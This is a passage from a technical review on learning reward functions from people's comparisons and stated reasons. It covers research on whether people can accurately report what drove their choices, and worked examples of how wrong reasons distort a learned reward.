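| | Value the user asked for | Other values, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| With correction | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The correction more than doubled the difference, but most of the gain came from the other values falling below their normal level. The requested value rose by only 1.6 points. A user who gives social justice a weight and leaves accuracy at zero probably wants accuracy unchanged. The uncorrected result is also surprising, because the other values hardly changed on average even though the directions overlap heavily. Evidently, an exact calculation inside the model doesn't give equally exact control over the text. With or without the correction,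 the effect was small enough that a user might not notice it in a single answer.

### The controls in ChatGPT

OpenAI added adjustable characteristics to ChatGPT on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can choose more, less or the default for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. OpenAI says in its help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT "will try to follow that style" in current and new chats.

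ChatGPT's tone controls are best understood as style instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that they probably work as an extension of custom instructions, the text users write to describe how ChatGPT should respond. OpenAI doesn't explain the mechanism in detail, but the controls also behave differently from weights. Doubling every weight in a weighted sum leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, because weights express only how features trade off against one another, whereas a user who sets all four characteristics to "more" is asking for more of each.

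Zhang and colleagues made sliders that set the strength of each feature. These also don't determine whether the system should give up warmth or brevity when an answer can't have both.

OpenAI tries to limit side effects in how it describes the settings. For example, the setting for less warmth is meant to make the tone more neutral while keeping answers just as long and complete. The help page gives sample answers but no measurements of how reliably this works. Users can't adjust accuracy, which is sensible, since few would knowingly trade it for enthusiasm.

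### Whether people get what they set

Zhang and colleagues asked 12 people to reproduce target texts, such as an email for a particular recipient, using either the researchers' sliders and other controls or ordinary prompts. Each text had four required properties. People achieved an average of 3.61 with the controls and 3.31 with prompts alone, a small but statistically significant gain. The sliders may not account for all of this gain, because the interface also suggested preferences, highlighted the words that each control affected and kept a map of earlier versions. One participant found that intermediate settings meant little until they had tried the maximum.

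Those participants knew exactly what text they were aiming for. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) came closer to testing personal preferences. Fourteen people rated their own tastes, such as budget against luxury, and then planned gifts, trips and meals with four versions of a chatbot. In one version, they set the steering with a slider from −100 to 100. Another set it by asking them to compare sample answers, and a third adjusted it according to their messages. The table shows correlations with the preference expressed in the chatbot's answers, measured by the answers' similarity to restaurant and shop reviews.

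| Version | Steering setting and answers | Person's stated taste and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | – | 0.11 |
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Comparisons beforehand | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learned from messages | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The slider brought the chatbot's answers closer to people's stated tastes than prompts did. But the closest match came from the version whose steering had almost no relation to the answers. One participant using that version ended up with a strong budget setting by mistake and kept asking for luxury options until the chatbot complied. People's own messages may therefore explain that version's match better than the steering does.

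The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-values suggest. With 14 independent observations, a correlation of 0.46 would have a p-value of about 0.10. The reported value is below 0.001, evidently because the analysis counted each message separately, although messages from one person aren't independent. People didn't feel significantly more satisfied or more in control with the slider than with prompts.

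Sliders may help most when people don't know what to ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways they differ and offers up to three of these as sliders, with labels such as "formality" or "urgency". In a study with 16 people, tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 with prompts. People reported less effort with the sliders but felt equally successful with both. Everyone found the suggested features worth adjusting, but 15 of the 16 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes.

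Participants were less sure that each slider changed only what its label described. Their median rating was 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above the midpoint. Some participants may also have wanted a change only because the system proposed it, as with the suggested reasons for people's choices.

These studies measure whether people can adjust the style of a text. Bo and colleagues gave people only one slider at a time, and none of the three studies asked people to divide a fixed amount of importance among competing features. No published study appears to have tested whether people can set several such weights and get the trade-off they prefer. A researcher could have people set weights for accuracy, brevity and warmth, then ask which they prefer among unlabelled answers produced with those weights, with equal weights and with weights inferred from their earlier choices. People might not prefer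 the answers produced with their own weights, even if the system applied those weights perfectly.

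## Whether people name the features that drove their choices

Feature queries, written reasons and weights set by users are only useful if people know something about what drives their choices. Studies of learning systems rarely check whether they do. Basu and colleagues had no record of their passengers' true reasons, and Peng and colleagues gave participants the reward function. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory psychology, where researchers vary something that may influence a judgement and then ask people whether it did.

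### Plausible reasons that weren't the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case for doubting that people can name the features that drove their choices. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

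Another of their experiments more closely resembles what annotators do when they rate several features of an answer. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Those who saw the cold version rated all three as more irritating. They insisted that these features had made them dislike the teacher, although the experiment showed that their dislike of him had lowered their ratings of the features.

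Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their decisions by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they decided. If so, an outsider who knows only the situation should explain a decision as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application in which they varied five facts, such as whether the candidate had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. Women read the application, rated the candidate on four qualities, and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who hadn't seen the application predicted the same effects.

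| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades should count, and the outsiders did just as well there (0.98).

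These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only five facts. If we treat the five as independent observations, the 95% interval for liking runs from about −0.94 to 0.79. The true effects are averages over groups of readers, so a woman who said that the spilled coffee made her like the candidate more could have been right about herself even if it had no effect on the average reader.

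The stockings study has a different weakness. Someone who praised the knit may have correctly reported the impression that decided the choice, without knowing that position produced it. Designers of a learning system can deal with position by randomising it. They need to know whether people can tell the influence of one real difference from that of another, which identical stockings can't show. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

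### Reasons for choices people hadn't made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that an individual, and not just a group, had given false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%). Including later reports, the figure was at most 26%.

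Independent raters found the reasons people gave for switched choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real ones. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this effect, called choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.

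Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, switched people's choices in the kind of task that developers use to train reward models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these choices, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 switched trials. One participant, who had compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

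The 9% figure probably understates how many people noticed something. Language models coded the trials, and counted a switch as detected only if the written justification explicitly said the answer wasn't the one selected. By a broader measure, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches. Many of the choices may also have been hard to decide, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

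Both experiments show that people can make up a reason from whatever option is in front of them. An annotator's justification may therefore fit the chosen answer without describing how the annotator chose it. But the experiments don't show that reasons for real choices are usually false, because the chosen option often has the feature that attracted the person. Keeping both options and the recorded choice on the screen would make a mix-up easier to notice, though people could still invent a reason.

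### Comparing reported weights with fitted weights

Researchers measure how accurately people report what drove their real choices by collecting many decisions from each person and fitting a weight for each feature. They then ask the person how important each feature was and correlate these reported weights with the fitted ones. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives a typical range of 0.40 to 0.70 for average correlations between weights measured in different ways, including reported and fitted weights.

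People often overstate the importance of minor features. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) asked British general practitioners to make prescribing decisions about hypothetical patients, each described by 12 or 13 pieces of information. On average, only four of these influenced a doctor's decisions. The doctors' stated weights corresponded moderately well to the weights fitted to their decisions, but the doctors overrated some pieces of information. Their statements resembled what they looked up more than what they used; a doctor could, for example, check every patient's age without letting it affect the prescription.

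People might still recognise weights that they can't state. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested this by asking people to pick out their own weights from a set that included other people's. Many could do so, which suggests that they knew more about their weights than the numbers they gave had shown. This supports systems that show people the reasons inferred for their choices and let them correct those reasons.

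However, the results for doctors were less encouraging. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports that 32 doctors tried to pick out their own policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones fitted to their decisions. Harries considered and rejected the explanation that doctors knew the weights they used but couldn't express them.

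A poor correlation can also come from the fitted weights. If people change how they decide during a study, a single set of weights fitted to all their decisions describes none of them well. *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006) avoids this by refitting the weights over a moving window of decisions. In its experiments, people who learned to make predictions from four cues knew quite accurately how they were using them.

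*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence that people know how much weight they give each feature. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described in a table of nine features. They then rated how much each feature had mattered and answered questions about its direction. Only about 40% of participants chose by adding up weighted features, as earlier studies had assumed everyone does, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models of simpler strategies, such as deciding by a single feature or giving every relevant feature the same weight.

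The table shows the average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights. In the first homes study, everyone saw the same pairs, and in the second, each person saw a different set.

| | Homes, same pairs | Homes, different pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Excluding people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most heavily weighted features | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
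| Outside observers reporting the person's weights | 0.63 | – | 0.32 |

The observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned more money for more accurate answers, but the participants' own answers were still more accurate. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their decisions no better than outsiders do. Participants could have drawn on other knowledge about themselves, so the result doesn't prove that they introspected. For a learning system, it doesn't matter how people know their weights if their reports are accurate.

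Experts also underestimated how accurate participants would be. The 147 decision scientists and others in the field who predicted the result for homes expected a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three expected one as high as 0.80. But individual participants ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict who would be accurate. A system therefore can't identify reliable users by asking how well they know themselves.

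In a 2026 thesis, Farber found much less agreement. Only 12.9% of 471 people had the same features at the top of both their stated ranking and the ranking inferred from their food choices. But each person made 27 choices between foods with nine features. In simulations, Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices to measure one person's weights accurately, so errors in the inferred rankings may explain much of the mismatch.

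The conditions in Morris and colleagues' study favoured accurate reports. The table listed every feature by name, the options differed substantially on each one, and the researchers told people to pay attention to how they chose. By contrast, a passenger watching two simulated drives first has to notice how they differ. Morris and colleagues also asked about the weights behind 100 choices together, so we can't tell from their correlations how often people could have named the feature that decided any one choice.

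### Four errors that produce the same answer

Suppose a passenger wrongly names distance to other cars as the feature that decided their choice. The system records the same answer whatever caused the error, but the designer needs a different fix for each cause.

| Error | What really happened | What the designer could try |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the cause | Lane position decided the choice without the passenger realising it | Show the pair again with equal distances and see if the choice changes |
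| Having no word or option for it | The passenger liked the gentle braking, but braking isn't on the list | Offer "something else" and a text box |
| Giving a respectable reason | The passenger liked the faster drive but wanted to sound careful | Let people answer in private, or infer the weight of speed from further comparisons |
| Reporting general importance | Distance usually matters most to the passenger, but speed decided this choice | Ask about a pair with almost equal distances |

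The students who blamed the teacher's accent for their dislike didn't know the real cause. Nothing suggests that they lacked the words or wanted to hide the truth. Adding options to the list wouldn't have helped them identify it.

When the right option is missing, the problem is harder to detect, because a forced answer looks like any other. Katz and colleagues' results with drivers suggest that this is common. Some causes are also hard to name. Nisbett and Wilson point out that we have few words for posture or tone of voice, although both affect how we judge people. The way a robot moves could be hard to describe too.

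The business students who ranked salary sixth may have given an answer that sounded respectable. Morris and colleagues warn that people may hide social biases in their choices or avoid recognising them. Their participants had little reason to be embarrassed about preferring a bigger kitchen or a better plot, so the high correlations may not carry over to choices between job applicants or political answers.

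Someone who reports how much features matter to them in general, rather than in the choice they just made, may know their weights and still give the system the wrong answer. Asking, for example, "Which of these differences made you pick this drive?" is less likely to cause this error than asking "What mattered to you?"

### When people's answers are more accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and few other plausible causes compete with it. This suggests asking about a short list of features and choosing pairs that differ clearly in some of them. Morris and colleagues' results fit this advice, since most people who decided by a single feature could name it. But people who used several features were also quite accurate, and the study didn't vary the length of the list.

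In the experiment with photographs, people were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces looked very different than when they looked similar. They noticed more switches when they could take as long as they liked to choose, so giving people enough time may prevent more mistakes than making the options less alike.

Asking people immediately, as the driving system does, should also help, because people forget what they saw and fill the gaps with stereotypes. But Nisbett and Wilson's participants were often wrong even seconds later, while Morris and colleagues' participants answered accurately after 100 choices. Repeated choices may have given them more chances to notice what they were doing.

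Expertise helps most where experts learn explicit rules and follow them. Nisbett and Wilson use this to explain why clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could partly describe how they weighed information. But an expert can recite a rule without having applied it in the case at hand. The general practitioners had plenty of training and still overrated minor information. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to help either. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate.

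### How giving reasons can change a preference

Asking people to explain a preference can change it, which is a problem even if the explanation is accurate. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. In a second experiment, analysing reasons made students less likely to choose courses that earlier students had rated highly.

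Wilson and Schooler suggest that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to match. But disagreeing with experts about jam isn't necessarily a mistake. Wilson and other colleagues therefore used a better test in 1993, letting students choose a poster to take home. A few weeks later, students who had explained their preferences before choosing were less satisfied with their posters than those who hadn't.

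The effect of giving reasons depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, also found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but more accurate when estimating facts they were unsure of. This suggests that asking people for reasons is more likely to impair their judgment of an answer's tone than their checking of its arithmetic.

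False feedback can also have lasting effects. In experiments Wu cites, people who had accepted a switched photograph later tended to prefer that face, and secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Wojtowicz and colleagues' system displays inferred reasons, which could have a similar effect.

All of these results come from laboratory psychology, and the timing in a learning system is different. Basu and colleagues asked for the reason after the choice, so the question couldn't affect that choice but could affect later ones. A passenger who has just named distance may pay more attention to distance in the next pair. This might partly explain why comparisons had a higher rationality coefficient when each came with a feature query. The passengers may have become more consistent because they started following their own explanations.

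Basu and colleagues' participants preferred the driving learned from rich queries, which is some evidence that the questions did no serious harm. But they judged the driving after answering the questions, so any change the questions made to their preferences could have affected that judgement. A better test would randomly assign people to give reasons or not, and have them judge the resulting drives some weeks later.

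## What a wrong answer does to the learned reward

The distance passenger from the earlier example has true weights of 0.7 for distance, 0.2 for speed and 0.1 for lane position. Suppose this passenger correctly picks trajectory A but wrongly says that lane position decided it. How much this error distorts the learned reward depends largely on how reliable the system assumes stated reasons to be.

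### One wrong reason

Trajectory A has one unit more distance than B, one unit less speed and one unit more of the lane feature. After the passenger chooses A, the distance and lane passengers each have a probability of 0.471, so the reason given determines which becomes more probable.

With a rationality coefficient for feature answers (β_F) of 2.5, the formula predicts that a distance passenger will name lane position 14.8% of the time and a lane passenger 66.2% of the time. The answer "lane position" therefore lowers the probability of the true weights to 0.178. With a β_F of 10, the predicted rate of this mistake for a distance passenger is only about once in 400 answers. A different passenger is then a far more likely explanation than a mistake, and the probability of the true weights falls to 0.0025. If people actually make this mistake 15% of the time, the system with a β_F of 10 is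 overconfident, because it treats a fairly common mistake as strong evidence against the true weights.

Comparisons can correct the error a wrong answer causes if the two passengers would answer them differently. Suppose two trajectories have equal speeds, but one has a unit more distance and the other has a unit more of the lane feature. The table shows how the probability of the true weights changes as the passenger answers such comparisons correctly, with the comparison coefficient β_C set to 5.

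| | β_F = 2.5 | β_F = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| After "A" and "lane position" | 0.178 | 0.0025 |
| After one correct comparison | 0.766 | 0.047 |
| After two | 0.939 | 0.487 |
| After three | 0.966 | 0.922 |

After three correct comparisons, the overconfident system has roughly the same belief as the other system had after two. Ghosal and colleagues show more generally that a higher assumed coefficient concentrates the belief on fewer reward functions. This matters most if the system stops asking early or uses its current belief to choose the next question.

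### Random mistakes and a fixed wrong answer

A passenger who names features at random says "distance" as often as "lane position", so on average the answers don't favour either of the two passengers being compared. But after six random answers, the odds between those two are typically off by a factor of about 20 if β_F is 2.5, and about 160,000 if it is 10.

Random answers also make the learned weights too similar, unless the system allows for them. This lasting effect doesn't show up in the three-passenger example, but it does with a fourth candidate who weights all three features equally and would therefore name each one a third of the time. With β_F at 2.5, ten random answers about the opening pair, split as evenly as possible, favour this candidate over the distance passenger by about 10 to 1.

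A passenger who names lane position every time does more harm. If every pair is like the opening one, the choices can't distinguish the distance passenger from the lane passenger, and each answer multiplies the odds against the true weights by 4.5. After five answers, the odds are about 1,800 to 1. With a lower coefficient, the odds grow more slowly, but they still grow with each answer.

On pairs that trade distance against lane position, each correct choice contradicts the stated reason. In this example, the correct choices outweigh the wrong reasons if β_C is higher than β_F. When β_C is 5 and β_F is 2.5, each question multiplies the odds of the true weights by 4.5, but when β_F is 10, each question divides them by 20. But feature queries add the most on pairs like the opening one, where the choice can't show that the reason is wrong.

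### Which mistakes researchers have tested

Most simulations include only random mistakes, or none. Basu and colleagues varied the answers from random to perfect, but their simulated passengers never favoured a particular wrong feature. Gopalakrishnan and Soni added noise to the scores but not to the named features. Hwang and colleagues drew some reasons at random, with probability proportional to how well each explained the choice, because they expect real people to cite a secondary factor occasionally. This varies the reasons but doesn't test what happens when a person cites the same wrong factor every time.

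Ghosal and colleagues simulated systematic errors in demonstrations, not in stated reasons. Their simulated people were short-sighted, fixated on the most intense moments, or too optimistic. Fitting the coefficient to each person's behaviour improved learning in the first two cases but not with optimism. Learning was often still much worse than when the system was given the exact bias. A single coefficient can only describe how often people err, not the direction of their errors.

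The most direct test of wrong reasons comes from work on language models. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) trains a model on choices between answers and on a language model's explanations of those choices. It also trains two other models on the same choices with wrong explanations. GPT-4o compares each of these models' answers with those of a model trained on the original explanations.

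| Explanations in training | Wins | Wins for the model with original explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, so that they belong to other prompts | under 1% | 99% |
| Negated, so that they state the opposite | 10% | 87% |

With the original explanations, the model had a win rate of only about 60% against one trained without explanations. Wrong explanations were therefore very probably worse than none, although the published comparison doesn't test this directly. Shuffling the explanations, which is closer to random error, did more harm than reversing their meaning. That may be because the same network learns to write both explanations and answers, so irrelevant text can damage its writing as well as what it learns about people's preferences. The two tests also started from different explanations, detailed ones for shuffling and general ones for reversal. We can't infer from these win rates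 how far a robot's estimated weights would move.

Theoretical work covers a wider range of mistakes. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020), a program labels an example and points to an earlier one as its justification. If the label is wrong, a teacher corrects it and names a feature that distinguishes the two examples, such as stripes for a zebra and a horse. The paper gives two algorithms that tolerate arbitrary answers from the teacher on some examples, including systematic mistakes. But these algorithms learn to classify examples, not to estimate how much a person values each feature.

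No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a reward function on human comparisons with deliberately false reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected people's reasons for 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, with tags such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". They compared training with and without the tags, which doesn't show the effect of wrong tags. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs with the learned human reward and in 67.5% with only the task reward. That difference measures the benefit of the human feedback as a whole, not of the tags.

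### When the system treats a reason as a constraint

The feature formula accounts for people sometimes naming the wrong feature, but ReCouPLe, the method of Hwang and colleagues, does not. It splits the reward into a part along the stated reason and a remainder, and its equality variant trains the remainder to be equal for both options.

In the earlier example with two cubes, the person picks the large red cube for its size. If they say "it's red", colour becomes the reason and size the remainder. Size adds 1.6 to the large cube's reward and 0.8 to the small one's, and training pushes this difference towards zero. If training removes the difference and changes nothing else, the reward no longer depends on size. A small red cube then scores 1.2 points higher than a large blue one, compared with 0.4 before anyone gave a reason. With the right reason, the large blue cube would instead have scored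 0.8 points higher.

An engineer could limit this damage by weakening the penalty on the remainder. But most of the method's benefit came from restricting the remainder, so a weaker penalty would also lose much of the benefit of correct reasons. The extra pairs that Peng and colleagues create by swapping unmentioned features carry a similar risk, because they can be labeled wrongly if a person forgets to mention a feature that matters.

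A wrong ranking can be even harder to correct. Suppose the distance passenger ranks lane position first, speed second and distance last. Treated as a strict constraint, this ranking permanently rules out the true weights and leaves only the lane passenger's weights. With the softer ranking formula and a coefficient of 2.5, the true weights keep a probability of 0.078. One correct comparison that separates the two passengers then raises it to 0.54.

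*Masked IRL* (2025) provides experimental evidence for the softer approach. The experiments combine demonstrations by a simulated robot arm with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o marks which of 19 measurements, such as the laptop's position, are relevant to the instruction. A strict version sets the unmarked measurements to zero. The soft version changes each of them at random and penalises any resulting change in the reward. Both versions did well when the markings were correct. With GPT-4o's markings, the strict version did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft version still learned well.

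The paper suggests that the strict version lost measurements it needed. However, in a separate check with clear instructions, GPT-4o kept all the relevant measurements, though about 21% of those it marked as relevant weren't. That check covered only preferences about a single feature, so GPT-4o may have missed some when several features mattered. With ambiguous instructions, it missed 9% of the relevant measurements, and 47% of those it marked as relevant weren't.

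Nayak and colleagues also use reasons as a soft training signal. Their network has a shared layer and two outputs, one predicting the reward and the other predicting the tags, and errors on the tags count only a fifth as much as errors on the choices. A wrong tag can distort the shared layer, but it doesn't directly tell the network to ignore anything. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), which studied how people comment on a classifier's explanations, found such feedback incomplete and noisy. Among other options, it suggests exploring methods that use the comments as weighted signals.

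### Assuming less reliable answers

The simplest defence against wrong answers is to lower β_F, but this also makes correct answers count for less, as the table shows for the opening pair. In the last row, the system assumes a 20% chance that the passenger picks a feature at random.

| Assumed reliability | True weights after the right reason | True weights after the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| β_F = 1 | 0.616 | 0.339 |
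| β_F = 2.5 | 0.794 | 0.178 |
| β_F = 10 | 0.997 | 0.0025 |
| β_F = 10, with a 20% chance of a random answer | 0.917 | 0.073 |

To include random answers, the system replaces the probability of each feature with

0.8 × P(f | w, q) + 0.2 × 1/d

where d is the number of features. With three features, every answer now has a probability of at least 0.067, and no single answer can change the odds between two candidates by more than a factor of 13. A low coefficient gives no such limit. If the trajectories differed by four units on each feature instead of one, a β_F of 2.5 would again reduce the true weights to 0.0025 after the wrong reason. This makes a chance of random answers the better protection against misread questions and wrong clicks, which can happen however large the differences are.

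Neither change protects against a passenger who gives the same wrong reason every time, because both treat mistakes as independent. A designer could instead assume a 20% chance that the passenger always names the same feature, whatever their weights are. If that feature is equally likely to be any of the three, even fifty repetitions of "lane position" change the odds by a factor of at most 13. One correct comparison that separates the two passengers can outweigh that. However, a genuine lane passenger gives the same answers, so the system would also need comparisons to identify them confidently. There seems to be no published test of this model on feature queries.

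The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues has a similar safeguard. It averages a person's edits for each feature, so ten identical wrong edits affect the feature's weight about as much as one, while each additional choice adds evidence.

### Checking the person

A system can also estimate how reliable each person is. Ghosal and colleagues do this by asking people to act on known reward functions, which takes extra questions. In their study of seven people, using the fitted reliability coefficients improved learning from demonstrations, which awkward controls had made difficult, and did not harm learning from comparisons. They note that reliability could also be estimated when the person's reward function is unknown, by averaging over the possible ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how closely annotators' comparisons follow the choice model that reward training assumes, and how to motivate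 annotators to follow it.

Consistency is a poor measure of reliability for feature queries. Someone who always names lane position is perfectly consistent, even if their choices depend on another feature. A system that looks only at the stated reasons would conclude that this person reliably cares about lane position. To check, it has to compare the reasons with choices in which the features favor different options.

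A check question is designed to do this. After the passenger names lane position, the system shows a pair that tests that reason. The table compares three such pairs, each starting from the probability of 0.178 after the wrong answer. In each case, the distance passenger gives the answer that fits their weights.

| Check question | Distance passenger picks the expected option | Lane passenger picks the same option | True weights afterwards |
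|---|---|---|---|
| Two trajectories that differ only in lane position | 62% | 97% | 0.123 |
| The original pair with equal lane positions | 92% | 38% | 0.352 |
| The original pair with B better on lane position | 88% | 2% | 0.911 |

The first question makes the estimate worse because it tests whether lane position matters to the passenger at all, not whether it decided the choice, and both passengers like a central position. The third question changes only the named feature of the original pair, but it reverses the difference instead of removing it. If the passenger still picks A, lane position probably wasn't the reason.

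Each check requires another comparison, so the passenger has to watch two more drives. The two options must also differ only in the feature being checked. A car can't move towards the centre of its lane without changing its distance from the edge of the road, and the two answers an annotator compares may be hard to rewrite so that only their tone differs. A passenger who remembers naming lane position may also pick a drive to stay consistent with that answer.

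Merker and colleagues use a related method for demonstrations in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Their robot looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next, which could mean that the person doesn't care about them or overlooked them. It then names such a feature, for example "distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. This tests the robot's guess, so the person doesn't have to name the right feature.

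### Asking less often and testing on new choices

Asking for reasons on only some pairs limits the effect of repeating the same wrong answer. Suppose every pair trades distance against lane position, the passenger always chooses correctly but gives the wrong reason, and the system asks for a reason after one choice in four. With β_C at 5, the choices outweigh the wrong reasons as long as β_F is below 20. If the system asked after every choice, β_F would have to be below 5. If every pair is like the opening one, asking less often only delays the error.

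Leaving out some reasons may do little harm to the learned reward. When Hwang and colleagues supplied reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, their equality variant scored 0.940 on the placing task with swapped colours, the same as with all the reasons, and only slightly lower on the picking task. But those reasons were all correct and identical, which real people's reasons wouldn't be.

Finally, a designer can test stated weights on choices that the system didn't use for learning, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with people's edits. If weights based on the reasons predict these choices worse than weights based on comparisons alone, the system can give the reasons less influence. This test can also catch systematic mistakes if the held-out choices separate the features. The distance and lane passengers would both pick A from the opening pair, so in a test of such pairs, the wrong weights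 would predict every choice correctly.

Such a test also needs more choices than one person may want to make. With 20 held-out choices, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a moderate difference between two sets of weights could easily be due to chance. A company can pool the results of many users to decide how much to trust reasons in general, but the pooled results won't identify a user who keeps naming the wrong feature.
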